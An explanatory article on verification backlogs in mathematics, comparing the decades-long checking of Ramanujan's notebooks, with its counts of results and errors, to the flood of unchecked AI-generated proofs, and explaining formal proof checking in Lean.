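# Verification backlogs in mathematics: what happens when a prolific source produces results faster than they can be checked

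## What is a verification backlog, and what does it take to check a mathematical claim?

A verification backlog is the stock of mathematical claims that nobody has yet checked. Some backlog nearly always exists, because writing down a result usually takes less time than checking it. It becomes a problem when one source produces far more than its readers can check. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920, left more than 3,000 results with almost no proofs, and checking them took most of a century. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a faster case. The two researchers set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers would need months to review.

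### Claims, conjectures and proofs

A *claim* is a mathematical statement that someone puts forward as true, with or without a proof. A *conjecture* is an unproved claim that its author believes because of evidence or intuition. For example, someone who sees that the squares of 3, 5 and 7 are odd might conjecture that the square of every odd number is odd.

An *informal proof* is an argument in ordinary language and symbols that shows a trained reader why a claim must hold. For example, the square of an odd number is always odd. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and is therefore also odd. Mathematicians writing informal proofs leave out whatever they expect the reader to supply.

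A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language exact enough for a computer to check. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the most widely used program for writing and checking such proofs in mathematics is Lean, which dates from 2013. Its users share Mathlib, a library of formalized definitions and theorems. Formalizing a proof can make it much longer. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) turned a textbook proof that √2 is not a fraction from about a paragraph into 140 lines of Lean. Mathlib already contained the theorem, so one line citing the library would have been enough.

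### What each kind of check establishes

The easiest check is to try some numbers. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for n = 0 through 39, but at n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A computer can run this test in an instant, but the first forty successes proved the claim only for those forty values of n.

Numerical tests are stronger evidence when the claim is that two formulas are equal, because unrelated quantities seldom agree to many decimal places. But numbers can agree this closely without being equal. For example, e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth.

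The value n = 40 is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all numbers. Anyone can confirm this one with a single multiplication. But a search that finds no counterexample leaves the claim neither proved nor refuted, and nobody knows in advance how far to look.

Mathematicians need a proof to establish a claim about infinitely many cases, and they traditionally check it by reading it line by line. The reader has to confirm every step, because one wrong sign can invalidate the main result. Kontorovich calculates that if an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 0.004% chance of being right. Real proofs are far more likely to be right because authors reread and repair their work, but the calculation shows why checking a few pages is not enough.

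*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) observes that checking a major proof may take months of expert effort. A reader has to understand the objects in a proof to follow it, and so is likely to notice if the statement being proved makes no sense. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes this as a second check that takes no effort beyond the first.

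Refereeing is reading on behalf of a journal, and it covers much besides correctness. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, separates five jobs:

- finding gaps in the argument;
- confirming that the theorems mean what the introduction promises;
- judging whether the result matters;
- judging whether other mathematicians can read and use it;
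- helping to decide, through publication, who gets the credit.

A referee with limited time who has seen a type of argument before may check only the details most likely to cause trouble, according to *Accepted proofs* (2023). Fukui also cites the mathematician Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals were never really refereed. Refereeing can catch serious errors, as it did in 1993, when a referee's questions exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The referees of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, reportedly stopped at "99% certain" because they could not check all the computations.

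Refereeing is also slow. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports that the time from submission to acceptance at the society's *Journal* is 265 days, down from 321. The median wait for a first decision was 38 days, so most of the time to acceptance comes after that decision.

The last kind of check is done by the *kernel*, the small core of a program such as Lean that decides whether a formal proof is valid. Lean's kernel only checks finished proofs, and its logic is simple enough for other programmers to write independent versions. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in the slides *Lean*. An odd number is one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that 3 is odd, a user supplies k = 1, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the user supplies k = 2, the kernel rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

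The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that when Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the user's file and the files it imports. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. If the list includes any besides Lean's three standard ones, the author may have left a step unproved or assumed something extra.

Running the kernel takes little effort compared with expert reading, but writing the formal proof has been laborious. In September 2025 Kontorovich guessed that discovering and formalising a result took perhaps 10, perhaps 100 times as long as discovering it and writing it up in the ordinary way. AI systems have since reduced that work. Fukui notes Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

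### True claims with bad proofs, and good proofs of the wrong claim

The rejected proof that 3 is odd is a bad proof of a true claim. Finding an error in a proof removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking system, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that experts confirmed the mistakes but the main conclusions survived revision. The error rate for this set is 100% if it counts papers with a mistake, but 0% if it counts papers whose main conclusions are false. A reported error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error it counts.

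Sometimes a gap found during checking stays open. Fukui tried to prove that no three-by-three magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. Translating the argument into Lean exposed a step that was not proved in the manuscript. This gap did not show that such a square exists, so the question remained unsettled.

The opposite failure, a valid proof of the wrong statement, is harder to spot. A proof has *statement fidelity* when the formal statement it proves matches the original question.

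Kontorovich gives an example from first-year analysis. The Archimedean property is the fact that for any positive number ε, however small, some natural number N makes 1/N smaller than ε. A user might write this in Lean as "for every ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε". However, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that users don't have to prove at every division that the denominator is not zero. N = 0 therefore works for every ε. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which takes three short lines, but the theorem no longer contains any information about small fractions. The error may go unnoticed until someone tries to use the theorem to show that 1/n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Requiring N to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

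Experts make such slips too. Kallel and El Louadi cite the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, whose statement contains an error term with a constant. The intended statement was that one constant works for every packing of spheres, but the version in the proof was weaker because it allowed the constant to depend on the packing.

A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question, although the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

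### The arithmetic of a backlog

*Checking capacity* is the number of claims available checkers can settle in a given time. Kallel and El Louadi treat it as expert hours divided by hours per claim. If a field has 80 expert hours a week available and each claim takes 20, its capacity is 4 claims a week. Finding more experts or reducing the hours each check takes can raise capacity.

A backlog grows by arrivals minus checks. If both rates are steady and the pile starts empty:

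- backlog = (arrivals per week − checks per week) × number of weeks
- wait for a new claim = backlog ÷ checks per week

The second line assumes that checkers take claims in order of arrival.

Suppose a source produces 10 claims a week and checkers can settle 4. The backlog grows by 6 a week, so after a year 312 claims are waiting. A new claim then waits 312 ÷ 4 = 78 weeks for a verdict, which comes two and a half years after the source began work. Each further week at these rates adds a week and a half to the wait for a new claim.

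| Arrivals per week | Checks per week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 312 | 78 weeks |
| 20 | 4 | 832 | 208 weeks |
| 10 | 8 | 104 | 13 weeks |
| 20 | 8 | 624 | 78 weeks |

Doubling arrivals more than doubles the backlog, because the weekly surplus rises from 6 to 16. Doubling capacity cuts the wait to a sixth, because the backlog is smaller and claims are checked twice as fast. If both double, the wait stays at 78 weeks but the backlog doubles.

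Eight checks a week still do not keep up with ten arrivals, and ten checks would only hold the backlog steady. If capacity rose to 12 checks a week after the first year, the checkers would need another three years to clear the 312 claims.

A backlog can involve long waits without growing. When items arrive and are checked at the same rate, the average number in the queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. This is Little's law, which *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* illustrates with shoppers in a supermarket. A journal that accepted two papers a week, each after 265 days, would have about 76 in hand at any moment, and still about 76 a year later.

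Waiting times can also make a backlog look smaller than it is. Suppose nobody ever checks 3 of the 10 weekly claims, perhaps because no specialist wants them. The queue for the other 7 grows by only 3 a week, reaching 156 after a year, and the wait falls to 39 weeks. But the claims nobody checks add another 156, so the total backlog is still 312. If nobody ever checks 6 of the 10, the other 4 have no wait, and the total is still 312.

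You and colleagues express the same limit as a ratio they call verification pressure, which is the rate of claims times the effort needed to check one, divided by capacity. If the pressure is at most one, checkers can in principle check every claim. Above one, they can check only a share equal to one divided by the pressure. In the example, the pressure is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so the share is 40%.

Somebody then has to choose which 40%. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people reviewing AI drafts, predicts that when the queue is congested, reviewers will let less risky-looking drafts through without scrutiny.

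### Two mistakes

A backlog invites people to build on false claims and to ignore true ones.

The first mistake is easy to make because, as the Simons Foundation points out, no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. Mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. The risk of error grows with the number of unchecked claims. If a theorem rests on 100 of them, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 37%.

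The second mistake is harder to notice. A website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that many are probably correct, but that no expert has volunteered to verify a substantial number of them. An unverified proof, even a correct one, is of little use to anyone who needs the result.

Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A reader who accepts them all accepts one false paper a day without knowing which, while a reader who rejects them all loses 99 correct ones. Avoiding both mistakes requires reading all 100, and the reader might still miss a subtle error. Kontorovich would not rely on such a system, and would prefer one that produced ten papers a year with formal proofs and statements that a mathematician could read and confirm.

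That standard is strict, since mathematicians already work with a literature that contains errors. Kontorovich answers that human papers contain clues to their reliability, such as how the author handles awkward special cases, whereas a hundred papers from one machine may all look equally good.

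## How were Ramanujan's notebooks checked, and how many claims were false?

Between about 1903 and 1914 Srinivasa Ramanujan filled three notebooks with mathematical results, and other mathematicians did not finish checking them until 1998. Bruce Berndt, the American mathematician who led the last and longest stage of the work, counted 3,254 results and thought that perhaps five or ten were seriously wrong. Both figures depend on what is counted.

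### Why the notebooks contain so few proofs

Ramanujan grew up in southern India and had little formal training. He entered two colleges and failed his first-year examinations at both. In 1912 he became a clerk at the port of Madras, and in January 1913 he sent some of his results to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge. Hardy urged him to come to England, and Ramanujan sailed in 1914. He fell ill in 1917, returned to India in 1919 and died in 1920, aged 32.

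Ramanujan's notebooks date from before his voyage to England. *Ramanujan's Notebooks Part 1* (Berndt, 1985) describes the first as 16 chapters followed by about 80 unorganised pages. The second is a revised and enlarged version of the first, with 21 chapters on 252 pages followed by about 100 unorganised pages. The third has only 33 pages. Most entries are formulas, and many involve infinite series, which are sums of infinitely many terms.

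Ramanujan kept the notebooks for his own use and probably felt that he could reproduce a proof whenever he needed one. Paper was also expensive, so he worked on a slate and copied out the results. Another likely influence was his main textbook, a *Synopsis* by the Cambridge tutor George Carr, which listed about 6,000 theorems with short proofs or none.

The missing proofs would often have had gaps. According to Berndt, Ramanujan frequently rearranged series or took limits without showing that these steps were valid. In Chapter 3, Ramanujan briefly sketches a proof of a formula that estimates a broad class of series. The argument does not work for any of his examples, but Berndt calls the formula deep and useful, and thinks mathematics would have lost something if Ramanujan had left it out.

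In other cases Ramanujan had no proof. He discovered the Rogers–Ramanujan identities while in India, but could not prove them until he came across them years later in a paper by L. J. Rogers. The notebooks therefore mix theorems with conjectures, and a reader usually cannot tell from the page which is which.

### The first attempts, 1920 to 1957

Hardy wanted the notebooks edited and published. In 1923 he published a paper on one chapter of the first notebook, which deals with hypergeometric series, a large family of infinite series. He told a colleague, B. M. Wilson, that the paper had taken three to four months of hard work. At that pace, the 21 chapters of the second notebook would take five to seven years, not counting the disorganised pages.

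While visiting Oxford in 1925, the mathematician George Pólya borrowed Hardy's copy of Ramanujan's notebooks, then returned it a couple of days later almost in a panic. He explained that as long as he had the notebooks, he would keep trying to verify the formulas and would never again have time to prove a new result of his own. Berndt found this story in notes that Wilson left, so it is second-hand. But the conflict it describes was real, because the few people who could check the entries also had their own research to do.

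Ramanujan's letters to Hardy contained about 120 results, and Hardy, Wilson and other English mathematicians proved most of them within a decade of Ramanujan's death, according to the University of Illinois page *The Editing of Ramanujan's Notebooks*. The notebooks were a much larger task. A plan to print them in 1927, alongside Ramanujan's published papers, failed for lack of money.

In 1929 Wilson and G. N. Watson, a professor at Birmingham, agreed to edit the notebooks. They concentrated on the second notebook and expected to need five years. Wilson took Chapters 2 to 13 and Watson Chapters 14 to 21. The plan allowed about six months of one person's time per chapter, which was more than Hardy had needed for his chapter.

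Wilson's progress was still far too slow. He died in 1935, at the age of 38, from an infection after routine surgery. In six years he had proved most of the formulas in Chapters 2 to 5, those in the first third of Chapter 8 and many in the first half of Chapter 12. By Berndt's count, Chapters 2 to 5 contain 298 results, and a third of Chapter 8 is another 36. Even if Wilson had proved all 334, he would have averaged about 56 a year, not counting Chapter 12.

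Watson proved most of the results in Chapters 16 to 21 and wrote about 25 papers based on the notebooks, but he lost interest in the late 1930s and nobody took over. According to the University of Illinois page *Proving the Claims Made by Ramanujan in His Notebooks*, the size of the project put others off.

In 1957 the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay published photographs of all three notebooks in two volumes. The edition has no commentary and reproduces even the scratch work, including a page containing only an unfinished sentence. It let many more people see the notebooks, which readers had previously known only from the originals and a handful of copies, but it did not verify any of the results.

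### Berndt's twenty years

In about 1967, seven years before Berndt began checking the notebooks, Robert Rankin, a number theorist at Glasgow, offered to lend him a copy. Berndt recalled in an interview with Krishnakumar (2012), *Rediscovering Ramanujan*, that he had said he was not interested.

In February 1974, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Berndt was reading two papers in which Emil Grosswald had proved some of Ramanujan's formulas. He realised that a theorem he had proved about two years earlier would prove them too. He borrowed the Tata edition from the university library to look for more formulas that the theorem could prove. He found a few, but the edition also contained a few thousand formulas that he could not prove.

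Systematic work began in May 1977, when Berndt set out to prove everything in Chapter 14 of the second notebook. The chapter contained 87 results and took him about a year. Berndt told Dixit (2024), in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, that he could not prove three of the formulas and that his former student Ron Evans proved them. In that interview Berndt dated the start to 1975, but his earlier interviews and the University of Illinois page *Ramanujan's Notebooks* give 1977.

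Berndt had not planned to go further, but then George Andrews, an expert on Ramanujan's kind of mathematics, visited Illinois and mentioned that Watson and Wilson's working notes had survived in the library of Trinity College, Cambridge. Berndt sent for a copy, went back to Chapter 2 and worked forward. In the preface to the first volume of proofs, published in 1985, he promised three volumes. There were eventually five, the last published in 1998.

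These dates and counts give rough rates for writing the results and for checking them:

| Work | Results | Years | Results a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan writes the three notebooks | 3,254 | about 11 | 296 |
| Berndt and Evans prove Chapter 14 | 87 | about 1 | 87 |
| Berndt and his helpers edit all three notebooks | 3,254 | about 20 | 163 |

At the Chapter 14 pace, the whole job would have taken 37 years, or until about 2014. The editors actually worked nearly twice as fast, checking 163 results a year, but Ramanujan had written them down at a rate of 296 a year. The editors could clear the backlog because he was no longer adding to it. If he had been, it would have grown by 133 results a year at those rates.

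Checking took up less than half of the 78 years between Ramanujan's death and the publication of the last volume. Watson and Wilson worked on the notebooks for at most ten years and Berndt for about 20. For most of the remaining 48 years, nobody was going through them systematically.

### What made the work faster

Watson and Wilson's notes helped most with the organised chapters. Berndt listed Wilson as a coauthor on the published versions of Chapters 2 to 5, and told K. Srinivasa Rao in a 2001 interview that he could not have completed the editing without Watson's work on Chapters 18 to 21. But the notes were no use for the disorganised pages, where a higher share of the results were new.

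Berndt also had many helpers, and he told Rao that the work was by no means a solo project. By 2001 he had supervised 17 doctoral students, ten or eleven of whom had worked on Ramanujan's mathematics, and he would call a specialist when he was stuck. The introduction to Krishnakumar's interview nevertheless describes him as the only person to have proved every theorem.

Many entries did not need a new proof because one was already in the literature, and Berndt recorded where readers could find it. Hardy had thought that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's work in India was rediscovery, but Berndt thought this much too high. He told Krishnakumar that at least two-thirds of the notebook material was new when Ramanujan died, and that well over half was still new when Berndt began editing it. In the meantime, other mathematicians had proved some of the results, often without knowing that Ramanujan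 had found them first. Tracing these proofs took some historical research, but the University of Illinois reports that Berndt spent the great majority of his time on results with no known proof.

One idea sometimes settled a whole group of entries, as Berndt's own theorem had in 1974. This also happened in Chapter 8, where Ramanujan seems to have found many theorems by manipulating divergent series, whose sums do not settle on any value. Berndt explains that an editor can prove these theorems rigorously by working where the series converge and then using analytic continuation, a standard method for extending a function beyond that region. Ramanujan did not know this method, but he could have done the rest of the proofs.

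Newer theory helped in a similar way with Ramanujan's modular equations, which are intricate algebraic relations between functions. Berndt used the theory of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions, to prove the harder ones. He was reluctant because Ramanujan had not worked that way. The proofs showed that the equations were true but not how Ramanujan had found them. In 2024 Berndt told Dixit that this was still "a huge mystery".

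The effort varied greatly from entry to entry. A rate of 163 a year is about one every two days, but Berndt told Krishnakumar that he had sometimes thought about a single formula for six months or a year without making progress. The pace on the easy entries is therefore a poor guide to how long the rest will take, which may be one reason the early estimates were so low.

### The lost notebook

Part of the backlog was out of sight for more than 50 years. Ramanujan worked until he died, and the results from his last year were on loose sheets that became known as the "lost notebook". Berndt's *How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?* traces what probably happened to them. The University of Madras sent Hardy a packet of papers in 1923 without recording its contents. Hardy passed a collection of papers to Watson, probably in the late 1930s, and Watson kept it for about 30 years.

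After Watson died in 1965, Rankin and another mathematician, John Whittaker, visited his widow and found Ramanujan's papers in his cluttered attic office. Whittaker later wrote that Watson's papers had been due to be incinerated within days. Rankin sorted them over three years and sent Ramanujan's sheets to Trinity College in December 1968.

Andrews came across the pages there in the spring of 1976. The box held 138 pages in Ramanujan's handwriting, with very few words. Andrews had written his doctoral thesis on mock theta functions, which Ramanujan had described in his last letter to Hardy. He recognised these functions in the formulas, so he knew that the pages came from the final year of Ramanujan's life. In *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* (2012), an oral history, Andrews says he was probably the only person alive who would have known what the pages were.

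Berndt put the number of results in the lost notebook at about 650. By 2001 Andrews had worked out about 60% of them, though not all completely, and Berndt was working on the rest. Andrews expected the proofs to fit in two volumes. They took five, as those for the earlier notebooks had, and the last came out in 2018.

Two formulas on page 335 were among the hardest to settle. Each involves a double series, which is a sum over an endless grid of terms. Adding the terms in a different order can change the answer. For example, suppose a grid has 1 in every square on the diagonal, −1 immediately to the right of each 1, and 0 everywhere else. Every row adds up to 0, so adding row by row gives 0. The first column adds up to 1 and every other column to 0, so adding column by column gives 1.

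Berndt, Sun Kim and Alexandru Zaharescu at first could not prove the two formulas with the terms added in Ramanujan's order, but they proved them with the order reversed. They also proved versions in which both directions of the grid grow together, since Ramanujan may have meant that. *New pathways and connections in Number Theory and Analysis* (2016) notes that the three had by then proved both formulas, under different conditions on the order of summation. The last open claim in the lost notebook was one of the two formulas in Ramanujan's order. Berndt, Junxian Li and Zaharescu proved it in 2019, 99 years after his death.

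### How many results are there?

Writers give several totals for the notebooks:

- **3,254** is Berndt's count, which he made chapter by chapter as he went along. He told Rao that it was not official, because it depends on how the reader counts. If Ramanujan illustrated a theorem with five examples, Berndt might count the five as a single corollary. He said that someone else might get 3,000 or 3,500.
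- **3,542** appears in the introduction to Krishnakumar's interview. Her own question to Berndt later in the interview has 3,254, so somebody probably swapped the digits.
- **3,000 to 4,000** is Hardy's estimate, which he made long before anyone had gone through all the entries.
- **3,900** is a figure that popular accounts often repeat for Ramanujan's results as a whole. It may come from adding the lost notebook to the other three, since 3,254 and 650 make 3,904.

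The error rate depends little on which total is used. Ten errors are 0.33% of 3,000 results and 0.25% of 4,000. The number of errors matters much more and is less certain.

### How many are false?

The best-known figure, that 99.7% of the results are correct, comes from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Rocke posted a question there in December 2018 titled *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct*. Carlo Beenakker replied that it was greater than 99.7% and cited an interview with Berndt. His reply runs a sentence from the journalist's introduction together with several of Berndt's answers, so the journalist's total of 3,542 appears to be Berndt's.

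In an interview, Krishnakumar asked Berndt whether he had found any serious errors. He answered that there were a number of misprints, and then said, "I did not count the number of serious mistakes". He estimated "maybe five or ten out of over 3,000 results". A blog reposted the interview in 2012, but the original is older and probably appeared in the Indian magazine *Frontline* in 1999.

Berndt's estimate of five to ten errors in 3,254 results would mean that between 99.69% and 99.85% were correct. The familiar figure matches the lower end of that range. It also looks more precise than his estimate, which he made from memory after going through every entry.

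Berndt's other statements are similar. In 1985, when he had published only the first nine chapters, he wrote that the notebooks contained "very few serious errors". In *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* he says that no more than half a dozen of more than 3,200 results are incorrect, which would be an error rate of under 0.2%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three statements come from Berndt. A reader could in principle check them against the five volumes, which cover the notebooks entry by entry.

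Ramanujan's rediscoveries added nothing to mathematics, but they are a fair test of his methods because he had few books and had worked out many of the known results for himself. Results that others had already proved were bound to be true, so the error rate can also be calculated without them. If all the errors were among the two-thirds of entries that were new in 1920, the error rate for those entries would be between 0.2% and 0.5%.

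### What counts as an error?

Berndt's estimate covers only serious errors, so it leaves out misprints. It also leaves out several entries that look false but, according to Berndt, are generally correct when interpreted properly.

One example is the expression Σ1/x, which Ramanujan used in more than one sense. Sometimes he meant the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to the last whole number that is not greater than x. Often he meant a smooth curve that agrees with this sum when x is a whole number. In other places he may have meant the natural logarithm of x plus Euler's constant, which is about 0.577. The three readings give different values:

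| What Σ1/x means | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum up to x | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| The smooth curve | 1.500 | 1.680 |
| The logarithm plus Euler's constant | 1.270 | 1.494 |

Ramanujan did not always explain his notation, so the editor has to work out its meaning from the context. An exact formula can be true under one interpretation and false under another.

Missing conditions raise the same difficulty. For example, the formula 1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x) is true when x is between −1 and 1. At x = 2 the left side grows without limit, while the right side is −1. Stated without a condition, the formula is false for many values of x. Ramanujan rarely stated such conditions, and in many cases Berndt could discover them only by constructing a proof.

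It is reasonable to read the notebooks generously, because Ramanujan was writing for himself and Berndt is confident that he generally knew which of his series converged. Counting every unstated condition as an error would mostly measure how he kept his notes. But an editor who tries several readings and keeps the one he can prove will find fewer errors than a reader who takes the page literally. Before Berndt supplied the conditions, anyone who used a formula straight from the notebooks would have had a greater than 0.3% risk of getting a wrong answer. Berndt does not estimate how much greater the risk was.

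Some entries do not fit either category. In the first volume, which covers 759 results, Berndt could not work out what Ramanujan meant in "a few instances". If "a few" means three, and the rest of the notebooks were equally obscure, there would be about 13 such entries in all, more than the highest estimate of serious errors. Counting them as errors could therefore more than double the error rate, while leaving them out would hardly change it.

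The error rate also depends on how finished the notes were. Ramanujan tried out his ideas on a slate, copied what he wanted to keep, and later revised the first notebook into the second, so he had probably dropped some mistakes before anyone else saw the results. The lost notebook had no such revision, and in *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook* Berndt says more of it is incorrect, though he gives no number. Some entries were speculative, and Berndt doubts Ramanujan fully believed them. Others were incomplete, and Berndt is reluctant to call these mistakes because Ramanujan was dying and ran out of time.

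## Which of Ramanujan's claims were false, and how were the errors caught?

Most of Ramanujan's known errors are approximations that he believed to be more accurate than they are. The best documented come from his letters to Hardy, the lost notebook and the loose manuscripts published with it. This list therefore only partly overlaps with the five or ten serious errors that Berndt estimated for the three earlier notebooks.

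### The formula for counting primes

In his first letter to Hardy, in January 1913, Ramanujan wrote that he had found a function giving the number of primes below x. He claimed that the difference from the true number was "generally 0 or some small finite value", however large x became. For x up to 100 million, he expected no error in most cases and an error of 1 or 2 in some.

Ramanujan gave the function in three forms. As Hardy (1940) showed in *Ramanujan*, a book of twelve lectures, the three are practically the same. One of them is

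R(x) = li(x) − ½ li(x^(1/2)) − ⅓ li(x^(1/3)) − ⅕ li(x^(1/5)) + ⅙ li(x^(1/6)) − …

Here li(x), the logarithmic integral, is the area under the curve 1/log t up to t = x, where log is the natural logarithm. Gauss had used li(x) alone to estimate the number of primes. Bernhard Riemann had already written down the longer series, but Hardy concluded that Ramanujan found it independently.

| x | Primes below x | Error of R(x) | Error of li(x) |
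|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 0 | +10 |
| 10,000 | 1,229 | −2 | +17 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 | −5 | +38 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | +29 | +130 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | +88 | +339 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | +97 | +754 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | −79 | +1,701 |

Ramanujan reported errors only for x = 50, 300 and 1,000, and none was larger than 0.2. At x = 100,000 the error is already larger than he allowed. The largest error Hardy knew of was 228, at x = 90 million. The formula is still remarkably accurate. At x = 100 million it is off by 97 in 5.76 million, or less than 0.002 per cent.

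The last row of the table corrects a mistake by Hardy. He took the number of primes below 1,000,000,000 from Ernst Meissel, who had calculated it in the 1880s, and noted that Bertelsen had confirmed it. Their figure, 50,847,478, is 56 too low, so Hardy gave the error of R(x) as −23 instead of −79.

### Why the prime formula fails

The explanation involves the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Euler showed that it also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about how the primes are spread out. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. He found that the number of primes up to a given value depends on the function's zeros, the points where it equals 0.

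The real zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on, hardly affect the count. Infinitely many other zeros are complex and come in pairs, the first at about ½ ± 14.13i. Riemann's exact formula for the number of primes up to x contains a wave for each pair, which alternately raises and lowers the count as x grows. R(x) is the formula without these waves.

The wave from the first pair has a height of about 2√x ÷ (14.1 × log x). At x = 1,000 that is 0.65, too little to change the count by one prime. At x = 1,000,000,000 it is about 216. Ramanujan tested only values of x for which the waves are too small to notice.

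Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory was what the theory of primes might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros. *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, a chapter in the fourth volume of Berndt's edition of the notebooks, traces some of the faulty reasoning to an assumption that all the zeros are real. Ramanujan did not know the theory of functions of a complex variable, so he had no reason to look for complex zeros.

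Some time after reaching England, Ramanujan showed Hardy an argument meant to prove the prime number theorem and much more. The theorem states that the number of primes below x is approximately x/log x. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée-Poussin had already proved it in 1896, but Ramanujan's argument relies on two false statements.

One of Ramanujan's false claims concerns a sum over the powers of 2, which he estimated by replacing the sum with an integral. If his estimate were right, the powers of 2 up to x would add up to about x/log 2, or 1.44x, for every large x. For x = 1,023, that would be about 1,476, but the actual sum, 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512, is 1,022. For x = 1,024, it would be about 1,477, but the actual sum is 2,046 because it now includes 1,024.

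These jumps are easy to see when the sum stops abruptly at x, but in Ramanujan's version the terms fade out gradually, which smooths the jumps into a wobble of about one part in 100,000. Someone who tested his estimate to four significant figures would have found no error. When Hardy disputed the statement, Ramanujan amended his formula to include the largest part of the wobble.

### Two claims that hold for about twenty cases

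Ramanujan's first letter also contains a claim about the series 1 ÷ (1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …), in which the exponents are the square numbers. Written out, the series begins 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴. Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh π√n − sinh π√n ÷ π√n)

where cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic cosine and sine. The claim is true for every n from 1 to 19 and false at n = 20:

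| n | Ramanujan's expression | True coefficient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.10 | 24 | +0.10 |
| 8 | 100.23 | 100 | +0.23 |
| 14 | 1,040.39 | 1,040 | +0.39 |
| 18 | 3,947.53 | 3,948 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 7,336.52 | 7,336 | +0.52 |

The rounded values match the true coefficients nineteen times in a row. But the largest differences between the unrounded values and the coefficients grow towards one half, so a reader who kept the decimals would expect the claim to fail soon.

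Hardy called this false statement one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to all their joint work on partitions. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, where order doesn't matter. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number of partitions grows quickly with n, and before 1917 nobody had found a good estimate for large n.

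Hardy and Ramanujan found a formula for the number of partitions of n in the form of a series. The first term gives most of the answer, and later terms make smaller corrections. They tested the formula against a table that Percy MacMahon had calculated by hand up to n = 200. For n = 200, eight terms came within 0.004 of the correct value, 3,972,999,029,388.

A series of the same kind gives the coefficients in Ramanujan's letter, and his expression is exactly its first term. He believed this term was the whole answer. It is the main part, but the next term is roughly the cube root of the first in size, so it also grows without limit.

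Entry 29 in Chapter 5 of the second notebook fails at almost the same point. It concerns the number of ways of writing n as a sum of primes. For n = 7 there are three: 7, 5 + 2 and 3 + 2 + 2. Ramanujan claimed that these numbers are the coefficients of the series

1 + x² ÷ (1 − x) + x^(2+3) ÷ ((1 − x)(1 − x²)) + x^(2+3+5) ÷ ((1 − x)(1 − x²)(1 − x³)) + …

The coefficients are right up to n = 20, but the claim fails at n = 21, where the series gives 31 and there are only 30 ways.

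### Sums of two squares

Some whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, are squares or sums of two squares. Ramanujan claimed in his first letter that the number of them up to x is K (a constant of about 0.764) times the area under the curve 1/√(log t), plus a comparatively very small error. In his second letter he added that the error was of the order of √(x/log x).

Edmund Landau had proved in 1908 that the number is approximately Kx/√(log x). Ramanujan's integral agrees with this, so the claim in his first letter is true. The claim in his second letter is false. A fuller version of Landau's formula is

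Kx/√(log x) × (1 + c/log x + …)

Ramanujan's integral has c = 0.5, while the true value is about 0.582. This small difference produces an error that grows far larger than √(x/log x) as x increases. Hardy called the claim literally true but misleading because he was judging the first letter. Berndt and Moree (2024), in *Sums of two squares and the tau-function*, call it false. A count of Ramanujan's errors could reasonably include the claim or leave it out.

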